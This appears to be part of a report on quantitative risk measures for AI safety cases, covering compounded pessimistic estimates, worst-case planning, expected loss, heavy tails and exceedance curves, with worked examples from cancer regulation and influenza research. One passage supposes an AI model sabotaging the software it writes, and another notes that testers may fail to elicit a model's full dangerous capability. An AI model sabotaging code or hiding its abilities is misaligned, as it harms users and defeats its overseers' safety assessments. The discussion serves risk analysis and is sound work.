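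An analyst can also raise the figure without learning anything new, by splitting one factor into two. Suppose a factor's 95th percentile is 5.2 times its median. If the analyst describes that factor as the product of two equally uncertain ones and sets both at their 95th percentiles, the pessimistic value rises to 10.2 times the median, although the uncertainty about the product has not changed.

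How cautious the result is depends on the relative breadth of the factors' distributions and the correlation between factors, as well as the number of factors. Finkel also arrives at the 99.8th percentile for three lognormal factors and adds that the breadth of their distributions doesn't matter, but that is true only if they are equally broad. If one factor has a log standard deviation of 2 and the other two have 0.5, the pessimistic figure lies at the 99th percentile. If all the factors always rise and fall together, it lies at exactly the 95th.

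If an estimate multiplies five equally uncertain lognormal factors, each set at its 95th percentile, it has about a 1 in 8,500 chance of being too low. Some critics exaggerate the effect by multiplying the five 5% chances together, which gives 1 in 3 million. As Finkel points out, this counts only the cases in which all five inputs are too low, when one very large error could be enough.

Unequal caution nearly distorted a decision in 1985, when the US Environmental Protection Agency tightened its limit on lead in petrol. Opponents argued that the change would increase emissions of benzene, which causes cancer. According to Nichols and Zeckhauser, the agency had estimated the risk from benzene by extrapolating in a straight line from workers exposed to several hundred parts per million down to the few parts per billion in ordinary air. For lead, it counted only harms that studies had found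 at or near current levels of exposure, and its estimate for adults covered only white men aged 40 to 59. The lead estimate was still far higher, at possibly 5,000 deaths a year, against fewer than four cancer cases from benzene at service stations. If the two estimates had been closer, the difference in method could have determined the decision.

### Britain's reasonable worst case

The British government uses the reasonable worst case to plan for emergencies. Departments prepare a scenario for each risk in the classified National Security Risk Assessment, and the government publishes a shorter version of the assessment as the National Risk Register. Each scenario is meant to be the worst plausible form of the risk, excluding highly unlikely variations. Assessors also score its likelihood and impact, which gives readers more information than the worst case alone. A local authority or hospital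 can then plan for the scenario and expect to cope with anything milder.

The 2017 register had separate entries for pandemic influenza and for emerging infectious diseases. In the influenza scenario, up to half the population fell ill and up to 750,000 died. In the scenario for a new disease, several thousand people fell ill and up to 100 died. Covid-19, a new disease, killed more than 200,000 people in the United Kingdom, which was over 2,000 times the worst case for a new disease but well below the worst case for influenza.

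The largest figure in the register was big enough to cover Covid-19, but the plans were for influenza. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, published in July 2024, that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It found that planners had relied too much on a single scenario and had concentrated on coping with the effects of the disease instead of preventing its spread. The inquiry recommended that the government move away from single reasonable worst cases and assess a wider range of scenarios. In *Building Resilience* (2023), the Royal Academy of Engineering, which had reviewed the method for the government, also called for several scenarios for each risk.

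A worst-case scenario specifies many details besides the number of deaths, such as how a disease spreads and how much warning there is, and a plan can depend on them. Preparing for the deadliest scenario may not help with a milder one of a different kind. An AI developer could make the same mistake by choosing safeguards to fit a single scenario. If the worst case is a terrorist who asks for help with a pathogen, the obvious safeguard is a filter on biological questions, which would not stop the model from sabotaging the software it writes.

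### How extreme pessimistic estimates are

In 1989, Finkel presented evidence that some supposedly cautious assumptions about cancer were not cautious at all. This challenged the view, which critics often take for granted, that pessimistic assumptions produce absurdly high estimates. In *The Peril and Promise of Risk Assessment* (1991), Belzer, an economist at the White House budget office, relays the view that "reasonable worst-case" assumptions may overstate the expected risk by several orders of magnitude.

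One is the assumption that risk falls in a straight line as the dose falls. For vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical, a line based on high-dose animal tests gave a potency estimate nine times lower than one based on low doses. Enzymes in the body turn the chemical into a more dangerous substance, but they reach their capacity at high doses, so extra exposure adds little risk there. Assessors also usually added separate risks together, but asbestos workers who smoked had more than three times the cancer rate that addition would predict. And assessments ignored differences between people. Finkel tentatively estimated that 5% of the population is about 25 times more susceptible to carcinogens than the average person.

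For about two dozen substances, researchers had good enough data to compare predictions from animal studies with cancer rates in exposed people. Finkel reports that one group found the cautious methods agreed fairly well with the human data on average. The sample is small, the human data came mostly from relatively healthy workers, and agreement on average leaves room for large errors in both directions. Still, this finding is hard to reconcile with the claim that the methods routinely exaggerate risk by orders of magnitude.

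A high percentile may also be less cautious than it sounds. In a sample of 5,000 homes in Pennsylvania, the mean level of radon, a radioactive gas, was about 10 picocuries per litre, but only about a fifth of homes exceeded that level because a few very high readings pulled up the mean. Estimates of uncertain risks often have the same shape. The National Academies' *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, written by one member of an expert committee to represent part of the committee, gives the example of a lognormal estimate with a standard error of a factor of 10 in either direction. Its mean is 14 times the median, and its 90th percentile is 19 times the median. If the factor is 25, the mean and the 95th percentile are nearly the same, so reporting the 95th percentile adds almost no caution beyond reporting the mean.

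Best estimates can be unstable too. Finkel discusses two hypothetical animal studies that differ by a single tumour. Their best-fitting estimates of risk differ by a factor of 174, while their upper limits differ by only 25%. Belzer objects that upper limits are this stable because the model is insensitive to the data. The objection is fair, since a figure that barely changes with the evidence doesn't measure much, but an estimate that changes 174-fold because of one tumour is no better a basis for a decision.

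All this evidence concerns chemicals that cause cancer, so it can't show whether a pessimistic estimate for an AI system is extreme. It does show that a reviewer should not assume an estimate is too high merely because the analyst calls it cautious, since the analyst may have forgotten a factor that matters more than the pessimistic inputs.

### The costs of being wrong

An estimate that is probably too high may still be the right one to act on if underestimating the risk would do more damage than overestimating it. Finkel observes that anyone who reports a 95th percentile implicitly treats an underestimate as nineteen times as bad as an overestimate. That seems defensible when lives are at risk. But by the same reasoning, an analyst who multiplies three 95th percentiles treats an underestimate as about 455 times as bad, and one who multiplies six treats it as about 36,000 times as bad. Few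 analysts could defend the last ratio, and most would not know they had chosen it.

Talbot Page made the general argument in 1978. According to the National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, he compared the error of treating a dangerous substance as safe with the error of treating a safe one as dangerous. A regulator should weight the consequences of each error by its probability.

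Restrict the substance if p × cost of a missed danger > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm.

If missing a danger is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the regulator should act whenever p, the probability that the danger is real, is above 1 in 1,000. Page concluded that for many environmental risks "at least a reasonable doubt" about safety is enough to justify acting. He was thinking of substances with modest benefits, such as food colourings. Withdrawing a widely used AI model would probably lose far greater benefits, which would raise the threshold.

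Page's argument supports caution but not leaving out the probability, because it uses p directly and puts the caution into the costs, where others can see and dispute it. Nichols and Zeckhauser want the same separation. They argue that if people fear cancer more than other ways of dying, a regulator should give each cancer death more weight and leave the risk estimate alone.

A decision-maker who receives only a central estimate can't tell how much caution to add. A standard safety factor would be too large for some risks and too small for others, as the National Academies appendix on plausible conservatism points out, and only the assessor knows the full range. That is a good reason for the assessor to report the range, but it doesn't justify reporting only the top of it.

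### When the probabilities are unknown

If nobody can estimate p, Page's rule cannot be applied as it stands. Maximin, which does not require probabilities, is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Maximin* (2020) that regulators may reasonably follow it in some such cases, especially if the worst outcome is catastrophic and avoiding it does not cost too much.

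In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner sets out conditions for deciding by the worst case, most of which come from John Rawls. The people choosing must have no reliable probabilities and must care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. The other options must have possible outcomes they cannot accept. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic, so that an invented disaster cannot determine the choice.

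The economist John Harsanyi criticized maximin in a 1975 response to Rawls. He imagined someone in New York who can keep a dull, badly paid job there or fly to Chicago for an excellent one. Under maximin, this person should stay because the plane might crash. Anyone who followed the rule consistently could never cross a street. Harsanyi thought people should instead use the best probabilities they can form, however rough, and choose the option with the highest expected value.

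Gardiner's conditions rule out maximin for the traveller, who has a good idea of how safe flying is and cares a great deal about the better job. But they also make maximin hard to apply to a safety case. A useful AI model offers large benefits, so its developer can rarely claim that nobody cares about them. Refusing to release it can also have a terrible worst case, for instance if the model would have helped to stop a pandemic. And deciding which threats are realistic requires some judgement of probability, which maximin was supposed to avoid.

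Even rough probabilities can make maximin look unreasonable. The rule ranks system A above system B because A's worst case is 1,000 deaths and B's is 100,000. Suppose engineers reduced the yearly chance of B's large accident from about 1 in 53,000 to 1 in a trillion. B's expected loss would fall to 0.1 deaths a year, one twentieth of A's, but maximin would still rank A above B. The rule makes sense only if the analyst can't tell those two probabilities apart.

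### When the worst case is tolerable

If the worst case is acceptable, a safety case does not need to estimate how likely each scenario is. This is called the bounding argument. If no possible scenario causes a loss above the limit, the probability of exceeding the limit is zero. The chlorine plant cannot kill more than 20,000 people in one accident, so it satisfies any limit on accidents that kill 100,000.

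Regulators use a weaker version to decide which risks to study. They start with a deliberately pessimistic calculation and drop the risk from further analysis if the result is still negligible. According to the National Academies appendix, this screening analysis must be cautious enough that no real danger escapes full scrutiny. Compounded pessimism does little harm here, because a risk that is negligible at 139 times the median is also negligible at the true 95th percentile, which is 17 times the median. A system that fails the screen needs a more careful assessment but is not necessarily dangerous.

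For a catastrophic risk, the reported worst case has to be a real upper bound. A physical maximum qualifies if the analyst has counted everyone who could be harmed, and if the maximum and the limit are both per accident or both per year. A reasonable worst case never qualifies, because its author has deliberately excluded the most unlikely variations, and a catastrophe may be one of them. Whether pessimistic inputs are adequate depends on their percentiles. Setting three equally uncertain lognormal factors at their 95th percentiles leaves a 1 in 460 chance of a larger loss, which is far too high for a limit like the 1 in 10 million a year in Buhl and colleagues' example. To reach 1 in 10 million, the analyst would have to set each factor at about its 99.87th percentile, and data on rare events seldom support such a precise estimate.

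Buhl and colleagues' sketch uses the bounding argument that the model could not do serious harm even if it tried. AI developers have relied on similar claims about capability. The weak point of such an argument is the evidence for an upper limit on what the model can do, which must hold for every user and for as long as the safety case applies. Testers who get a model to complete a dangerous task learn that it can do at least that much. If they fail, the model may be incapable, or they may not have found the right prompt or tools, so failed attempts by one group of testers do not establish the limit on their own.

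## Reporting an expected loss

If the worst possible loss is above the limit, the bounding argument fails and the safety case needs probabilities. The simplest measure that uses all of them is the expected loss, the probability-weighted average. For the four invented scenarios, which ranged from faulty medical advice to the release of a pathogen, it is 0.1 + 0.16 + 0.3 + 2 = 2.56 deaths a year. The pathogen contributes 2 of those deaths, although it is by far the least likely scenario.

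### The case for an average

The expected loss from two systems together is the sum of their separate expected losses, whether they fail independently or for the same reason. Several teams can therefore assess one system each, and the board can add their figures. Quantiles can't be added like this. Suppose two independent systems each have a 0.8% chance of killing 1,000 people in a year. The 99% quantile for each is zero, but the chance that at least one of them fails is about 1.6%, so the 99% quantile for the pair is 1,000 deaths.

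An expected loss can also be measured on the same scale as an expected benefit, so one can be subtracted from the other. If a medical model is expected to cause 2 deaths a year and prevent 30, the expected net benefit is 28 lives saved a year. Doing the same with a worst case would require choosing a best case too.

Another argument is theoretical. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising expected utility, where utility is a measure of how good an outcome is. Their theorem does not specify how utility changes with the number of deaths. Minimising expected deaths is the same as maximising expected utility only if every death in a disaster counts equally, the 100,000th as much as the first. Systems A and B both have an expected loss of 2 deaths a year, but B is worse if later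 deaths in a disaster count for more, and A is worse if they count for less.

### Expected deaths from influenza research

The best-known attempt to calculate an expected loss for a man-made catastrophe concerns laboratory research on influenza. In 2012 two groups published experiments in which they altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. In 2014 the American government paused new funding for such work. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) supported the pause and gave an illustrative estimate of the risk.

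| Input | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a worker catches an infection, per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.2% | 4 infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years |
| Chance that the infection spreads worldwide | 5% | 60% | Simple models; a detailed simulation gave 10–20% |
| Share of the world's population infected | 24% | 38% | Past influenza pandemics |
| Share of infected people who die | 1% | 60% | A much weakened strain; recorded human cases of H5N1 |

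The first two rows give the chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year:

Low: 0.2% × 5% = 0.01%. High: 0.2% × 60% = 0.12%, which they round to 0.1%.

The last two rows and a population of 7 billion give the death toll:

Low: 7 billion × 24% × 1% ≈ 17 million, rounded to 20 million. High: 7 billion × 38% × 60% ≈ 1.6 billion.

Multiplying the rounded figures gives the expected loss:

Low: 0.01% × 20 million = 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year. High: 0.1% × 1.6 billion = 1.6 million.

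The article first printed death tolls of 2 million to 1.4 billion. Lipsitch and Inglesby corrected them in a 2015 erratum, but the old figures still circulate, for example in the ethical analysis *Gain-of-Function Research*.

A second source of data gives higher numbers. Laboratories at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases recorded 3 infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1% per full-time worker per year. The expected loss is roughly 10,000 to 10 million deaths per worker-year. At that rate of infection, a laboratory with ten full-time workers would have about a 10% chance of an infection each year, fifty times the 0.2% in the table. Lipsitch and Inglesby treat the 0.2% as a lower bound, because the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other levels of containment, but the 4 infections include none from those laboratories.

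The high estimate is 800 times the low one, mostly because the share of infected people who die could be 1% or 60%. The low estimate also combines all the low inputs, and the high estimate all the high ones, which is the same compounding that distorts pessimistic estimates. If the inputs are independent, the analyst can get a single expected loss by averaging over the uncertainty in each input and multiplying the averages. An analyst who gives 90% weight to a death rate of 1% and 10% weight to a rate of 60% gets an average rate of 6.9%. With a 15% chance of worldwide spread and 30% of people infected, the expected loss is about 43,000 deaths per laboratory-year, and 87% of it comes from the 60% death rate, which the analyst thinks unlikely.

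Lipsitch and Inglesby listed reasons why their figures might be too high. For instance, most of this research takes place in laboratories with extra precautions, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. But they also counted only deaths, and they used American accident rates even though other countries, some with looser standards, do this research too.

Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret experiments at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, reached a very different result in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015). He estimated that someone would catch an infection at his facility and pass it on far less often than once in 33 billion years. He started with the same American records and lowered the estimated risk step by step. Lipsitch and Inglesby disputed each of these steps in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*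 (2015).

| Fouchier's change | Reduces the risk by a factor of | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Count only infections with viruses, of which there were none | 4 | No evidence shows that virus laboratories have fewer accidents |
| Count the ten people with access instead of the laboratory | 3.4 | Some people with access spend little time there |
| Sealed cabinets, training, working in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
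| Vaccinate the staff | 2.9 | The accident rate already reflects vaccination for many pathogens |
| Give antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 | The rate already reflects prompt treatment, and the drug may fail against an altered virus |
| Infected staff shed less virus | 100 | 5 to 8 is more realistic, and only if someone notices the infection |
| Quarantine | 100 | The number is arbitrary, and staff must notice the exposure |
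| The virus has adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | Researchers chose ferrets because they resemble people |

Together these factors make the risk about 40 million times smaller. Fouchier gives no death toll of his own, but he considers the 60% death rate unrealistic because mild cases of H5N1 go unrecorded. Even with the highest toll, 1.6 billion deaths, his probability implies an expected loss of only about 0.05 deaths a year.

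Fouchier has some evidence, but the lack of recorded infections supports him less than he assumes. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* notes that none of the 11 laboratory infections reported in the United States between 2004 and 2010 spread to anyone else. He adds that a decade of transmission studies on other influenza strains had produced no recorded infections. However, statisticians consider zero events in n laboratory-years compatible with a rate of up to about 3/n. Even if all 2,044 laboratory-years had involved viruses, the rate could be as high as 0.15%, close to the 0.2% he wanted to replace.

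A more serious problem is that Fouchier multiplies the factors as if every infection had to get past every safeguard. In three incidents at the American Centers for Disease Control, staff moved dangerous material out of high containment because they wrongly believed it was harmless or uncontaminated. The original laboratory's cabinets, vaccines and quarantine can't protect workers in the laboratory that receives the material. *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (2019), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that human error hardly depends on the level of containment, and that Fouchier mostly discusses mechanical systems.

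If only 1 infection in 1,000 bypasses all the safeguards, the chance of a pandemic by that route alone is 0.2% × 0.1% × 5% = 1 in 10 million per laboratory-year, using the lowest estimate of spread. This is more than 3,000 times Fouchier's highest figure, which makes his estimate hard to believe. But Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate probably overstates the risk at a laboratory as careful as his, and they agree that an assessment should take some account of such precautions.

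Other estimates fall between the two. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape*, uses a 10% chance of worldwide spread and 140 million deaths. With Fouchier's own 1 in a million chance of an infection per laboratory-year, that gives 14 expected deaths per laboratory-year. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific later put the yearly chance of an accidental pandemic from all such research in the United States at 0.002% to 0.1%, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. Gryphon also estimated that an outbreak of an unaltered influenza virus from a laboratory would kill 4 million to 80 million people. If an altered virus killed as many, the expected loss from all such US research would be 80 to 80,000 deaths a year.

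An expected loss can help readers judge whether the research is worth its risk. Fouchier points out that natural influenza pandemics happen about every 30 years. If each killed a million people, they would kill an average of about 33,000 people a year, and research that reduced this by 10% would save about 3,300. That is more than Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate of the expected deaths from one laboratory, but less than their highest. They reply that the research should be compared with spending the same money on other influenza research, which might save as many people without the danger.

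### The "fallacy of the expected value"

An expected loss of 2,000 deaths a year is an odd description of this research, because in almost every year nobody would die, and in a very bad one at least 20 million people would. In *Risk of Extreme Events and the Fallacy of the Expected Value* (1992), the systems engineer Yacov Haimes argues that averages understate catastrophes by putting them on the same footing as minor events. Alongside the overall average, he would report averages for separate ranges of outcomes, which is the idea behind the partitioned multiobjective risk method (PMRM).

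Disasters do count in the average, though. System B's rare accident accounts for 1.9 of its 2 expected deaths. Haimes's objection to the average holds only if a death in a disaster should count for more than a death in a small accident, which is a moral claim that needs its own defence.

His objection is stronger if it is about the information an expected loss leaves out. A hospital near system B might plan for 100,000 casualties, while one near system A would plan for 1,000 at most. An insurer needs to know how large a single claim could be. Neither the hospitals nor the insurer can get these figures from an average of 2 deaths a year. This is a reason to publish the exceedance curve beside the expected loss, but it doesn't settle whether the expected loss is a good basis for choosing between A and B.

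Haimes also argues that managers care about the case in front of them, not the average over all similar cases. Part of the appeal of averages comes from repetition. A regulator who approves thousands of small, independent risks can expect the total harm to be close to the sum of the expected losses. The average for system B would take hundreds of thousands of years to settle near 2. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's argument doesn't depend on repetition, because their conditions apply to a single choice. Someone who rejects the expected loss for a one-off decision has to reject one of those conditions or give deaths unequal weight.

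### Giving disasters extra weight

Economists usually explain aversion to risk with a curved utility function. An extra $1,000 matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, so losing $10,000 is more than twice as bad as losing $5,000, and a cautious person will pay to avoid the gamble. To apply the same idea to deaths, an analyst can replace the number of deaths x with a measure of badness that grows faster than x:

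Badness of x deaths: D(x) = x^b. Expected badness: E[D(L)] = the sum of p × x^b over all outcomes.

With b = 1, each death counts equally. With b = 1.1, an accident that kills 100 times as many people is about 158 times as bad.

| b | Expected badness, system A | Expected badness, system B | Safer system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.30 | 0.68 | B |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| 1.1 | 3.25 | 6.13 | A |
| 1.5 | 34.8 | 601 | A |

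A slight curve is enough to make B look nearly twice as bad as A. The choice of b therefore matters, and people disagree about whether it should be above 1. Sunstein argued in 2007 that losing 200 million Americans, then about two-thirds of the population, would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200, since a country could hardly survive it. The case for keeping b at 1 is that each victim loses as much whether or not others die too. A regulator who spends $20 million to prevent one death in a disaster, but won't spend $5 million to prevent one in an ordinary accident, lets more people die than necessary.

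Some of this disagreement disappears if the analyst counts the loss properly. When a disaster closes hospitals and ruins harvests, more people die later, and those deaths belong in x. Setting b above 1 to account for them as well would count them twice. A stronger reason to set b above 1 is that a death count leaves out some harms, such as the end of a culture or of humanity.

The philosopher Lara Buchak locates the aversion to risk somewhere else. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she argues that a person may value each life equally and still reasonably care more about how badly things could go. Her rule, risk-weighted expected utility, starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. For losses, the same rule changes the height of the exceedance curve before taking the area under it:

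Risk-weighted loss = the area under 1 − r(1 − p), where p is the probability of reaching each size of loss.

With r(p) = p², a common example, a loss with probability p gets a weight of 2p − p². Suppose a policy either kills 100 people or kills nobody, with equal chances. The expected loss is 50 deaths, but the risk-weighted loss is (2 × 0.5 − 0.25) × 100 = 75. Someone who follows the rule would therefore prefer a policy that was certain to kill 60 people to this one.

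The same function gives 3.90 for system A and 4.00 for system B, which is almost a tie. When p is very small, 2p − p² is nearly 2p, so the rule at most doubles the weight of a rare disaster. A's large accident has a probability of only 1 in 1,000, so its weight nearly doubles too. Buchak's rule could favour A much more strongly only if r changed very steeply near certainty.

Under both approaches, the board can't simply add up the losses from separate models and has to know how their failures are linked. If twenty models share a flaw and fail together, b = 1.1 makes the result 27 times as bad as one failure instead of 20 times. Buchak's rule also violates one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, which is that mixing each of two gambles with the same third gamble shouldn't change which one a person prefers. Critics see this as a sign of inconsistency, while Buchak thinks the condition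 is too strict for people who care about the overall shape of a gamble.

### When the largest losses set the average

An expected loss can be impossible to pin down even if each death counts equally. The problem arises when the tail is heavy, which means roughly that the probability of a loss falls slowly as the loss grows. The standard example is the Pareto distribution:

P(L > x) = x^(−a), for every x from the minimum loss of 1 upwards.

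The exponent a sets how fast the tail shrinks. With a = 0.8, half of all losses are below 2.4. But the mean is infinite, because the sizes of the rare losses grow faster than their probabilities fall. In practice there is always some limit, such as the number of people alive. If no loss can exceed M, the mean is almost exactly

E[L] ≈ 4 × (M^0.2 − 1).

A cap of one million gives an expected loss of about 59, and a cap of eight billion gives about 378. Losses above one million have a probability of about 1 in 63,000, but allowing them makes the expected loss more than six times as large. If every loss above the cap is instead counted as equal to the cap, the results are about 75 and 474, respectively. An expected loss of this kind can't be interpreted unless the analyst states the cap and how it is applied.

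Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, describes a useful check. William Nordhaus, an economist, imagines a city that decides how far from a fault line people may build. It plans first for the earthquake that comes once in 100 years, then for rarer and rarer ones. If the safe distance soon stops changing, the city can ignore the remaining tail. If it keeps growing, no cut-off is safe. The same check works for an expected loss:

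| Outcomes included | Contribution to the mean, a = 0.8 | Contribution to the mean, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All but the worst 1% | 8.6 | 1.80 |
| All but the worst 0.1% | 18.5 | 1.94 |
| All but the worst 0.01% | 36 | 1.98 |
| All but the worst 0.001% | 67 | 1.99 |

When the exponent is 2, an analyst who misses the worst 1% of outcomes still gets 90% of the true mean of 2. With an exponent of 0.8, each step further into the tail roughly doubles the estimated mean. Historical averages are unreliable for the same reason. A record of 1,000 such losses might easily contain nothing above 5,600, and its average would then probably be around 18, a small fraction of the mean when losses are capped at eight billion.

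### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman gave the most influential argument that heavy tails can overwhelm an expected-value calculation. His dismal theorem, in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), combines a heavy tail with curved utility. It concerns how much people should give up today to provide one certain extra unit of consumption in the distant future. Weitzman uses a standard utility function:

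U(C) = C^(1−α) ÷ (1 − α), where C is consumption and α measures aversion to risk.

The value of an extra unit of consumption is then C^(−α), which grows without limit as people approach destitution. Weitzman assumes that the growth of consumption follows a normal distribution, which has thin tails. If economists know its standard deviation, the expected value of an extra unit is finite. But they have to estimate the standard deviation from limited data, and allowing for that uncertainty gives a Student-t distribution, whose tails shrink only as a power of the size of the shock. Consumption falls exponentially as growth gets worse, so the value of an extra unit rises exponentially while the probability falls much more slowly. The expected value is therefore infinite for any finite amount of data.

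Taken literally, the theorem implies that people today should give up almost everything to protect the future. Weitzman doesn't recommend this. He limits the loss from a catastrophe by putting a very large but finite value on the survival of civilisation. The answer then depends heavily on that value, much as the Pareto mean depends on its cap. He also argues that, other things being equal, an unlikely disaster matters more when its probability is vaguer, because the doubt fattens the tail. A speculative probability is therefore not a reason to ignore the disaster.

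Nordhaus replies that the theorem holds only if the tail is very heavy and utility falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. In his simplified version, the probability density of consumption c near zero is proportional to c^k, so a smaller k means a heavier tail.

Expected utility is finite if k + 2 − α > 0.

A heavy tail alone does not make expected utility minus infinity. With k = 1.5 and α = 2.5, the left side is 1 and expected utility is finite, but with k = 1 and α = 3.5, the left side is −0.5 and expected utility is minus infinity.

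Nordhaus then estimates exponents from actual economic collapses. They fall between about 2.3 and 4.5 in data on 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and in a second set of richer countries. With an exponent of 3, Weitzman's result would need an α of at least 4, which Nordhaus considers higher than economists normally observe. This evidence is less reassuring about a global collapse, because every country in the data could trade with an outside world that was still working. *Testing the dismal theorem* estimates the tails of three climate-economy models and finds that two don't support the theorem, while the third does when it gives the distant future enough weight.

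He also points out that the theorem includes no policies. If an asteroid could destroy humanity but nobody could stop it, the infinite loss would be the same under every policy and would give no reason to choose one over another. For a safety case, this is an argument for calculating uplift scenario by scenario, as the difference between two expected losses, because subtracting one infinite total from another gives no answer.

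### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Nordhaus also considers a case where the asteroid can be deflected for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's utility function, humanity should pay this however small the chance of impact, even 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus regards this as unrealistic and would treat extinction as extremely bad instead of infinitely bad. The smallest probabilities would then no longer justify the payment, but a large enough finite loss can still dominate the expected-loss calculation.

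The expected loss from extinction depends on whose lives are counted. A 1 in a trillion yearly chance of killing all 8 billion people alive is an expected loss of 0.008 deaths a year, far below system A's 2. If extinction would also prevent 10,000 trillion future lives, the expected loss is about 10,000 lives a year, and scenarios like this one could outweigh everything else in the safety case. A developer who counts future generations will constantly face this problem, but it will rarely arise if only present people are counted.

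One response is to treat very small probabilities as zero. In the eighteenth century, the French naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold of 1 in 10,000, reasoning that a healthy man of 56 ignores a similar chance of dying within the next day. Zeckhauser and Sunstein argue that people often give up too much to avoid a frightening but very unlikely harm, because they react to the harm and neglect its probability. But to correct this, they should multiply the harm by its probability, not round the probability down to zero.

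Buffon's threshold would reduce system B's expected loss from 2 deaths to 0.1, because the 1 in 53,000 chance of its large accident is below the threshold, while A's would stay at 2. The result also depends on how the analyst divides the scenarios. A pandemic with a 1 in 5,000 chance counts in full, but if the analyst splits it into ten versions with a 1 in 50,000 chance each, all ten would be excluded. Applying the threshold to the exceedance curve instead of to each scenario prevents this. Even then, a thousand developers could each dismiss a 1 in 20,000 chance of catastrophe and together create about a 5% chance of one every year.

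Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas present a deeper difficulty in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024). Their argument is mainly about gains, but it also works for losses. Most people would say that a 1 in 100 chance of 1,000 deaths gets worse if it becomes 1% less likely and ten times as deadly. After enough such steps, the chance is tiny and the death toll enormous. Anyone who ignores the final risk has to say that one of the steps made things better, or that a series of changes for the worse can end in an improvement. With only 8 billion lives at stake, though, there is room for six steps, after which the chance is still about 0.94%.

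Letting tiny probabilities dominate the expected loss has its own problem, because they can appear on both sides of a decision. If there is a 1 in a trillion chance that releasing a model leads to extinction, there may also be a 1 in a trillion chance that withholding it does, perhaps because the model would have helped to stop an engineered pandemic. Nobody can measure either probability, but if one is twice the other, that difference determines which option has the lower expected loss. Physicists who had to rule out a disaster at a particle accelerator at least had established theory to work from. When a safety case has nothing comparable, its author can report the expected loss with and without these scenarios. If the two figures lead to opposite decisions, the board will know that its choice depends on a guess about these probabilities.

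## Reporting the whole distribution and its uncertainty

An analyst who reports the expected loss both with and without the least likely scenarios has already found that one number is not enough. The natural next step is to report the exceedance curve, because a reader can calculate all the other measures from it. Kaplan and Garrick, whose list of scenarios underlies the curve, thought the curve was necessary. They objected to describing risk as probability times consequence, because this equates a likely small loss with an unlikely enormous one, and they wrote that a single number "is not a big enough concept" to convey a risk. They did not think averages were wrong, but they thought that calculating one discards a great deal of information.

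### Reading the curve

Analysts usually draw exceedance curves on logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies the value by ten instead of adding a fixed amount. Every accident with fewer than 1,000 deaths would fall within the first millimetre of an ordinary axis that is 10 centimetres long and runs to 100,000 deaths. On an ordinary probability axis, a yearly chance of 1 in 53,000 would look like zero.

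To read the curve, the reader finds a size of loss on the horizontal axis, goes up to the curve and then across to the probability. System B's curve begins on the left at about 1 in 100, the probability that B causes any deaths. It drops to 1 in 53,000 at 10 deaths, stays flat up to 100,000 deaths and then drops below the bottom of the chart. The flat stretch means B has no accidents of intermediate size. Real curves are smoother, but Kaplan and Garrick point out that they have the same two limits: the probability of any damage on the left and the largest possible damage on the right.

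The curve's slope shows which accidents contribute most to the expected loss. If the curve falls by a factor of ten for every tenfold increase in loss, accidents that kill 10 to 100 people contribute as much as those that kill 10,000 to 100,000. If the curve is steeper, small accidents contribute more, and if it is shallower, large ones do. On logarithmic axes, the area under the curve no longer gives the expected loss, and a tail that looks thin can account for most of that loss.

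### Uncertainty about the probability

Kaplan and Garrick observed that whenever they presented a curve, someone asked how confident they were in it. The question sounds odd because a probability already expresses confidence, but they made sense of it by separating probability from frequency. Someone who knows nothing about how a badly bent coin behaves might give it the same 50% chance of landing heads on the next toss as a new coin. Over 10,000 tosses, however, the new coin will land heads about half the time, while the bent one might do so 30% or 70% of the time.

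If an analyst could run the system in a safety case for millions of years and record how often each size of loss occurs, the result would be one exceedance curve. Nobody has run that experiment, so the analyst has several candidate curves and a degree of belief in each. For example, a developer might think there is a 60% chance that its safeguards work as designed, a 30% chance that skilled users can get past some of them and a 10% chance that they hardly work.

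| Deaths in a year | Safeguards work (60%) | Partly work (30%) | Hardly work (10%) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 244 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 8,700 |
| 100,000 or more | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 20,000 | about 1 in 188,000 |

The three middle columns form a family of curves. The "partly work" curve is also the 90% curve, meaning the developer is 90% confident that the true frequency is no higher. The mean in each row is 60% of the first frequency plus 30% of the second plus 10% of the third. For 1,000 or more deaths, the mean is more than twice the 90% curve, so a developer who reported only the 90% curve to seem cautious would understate the risk.

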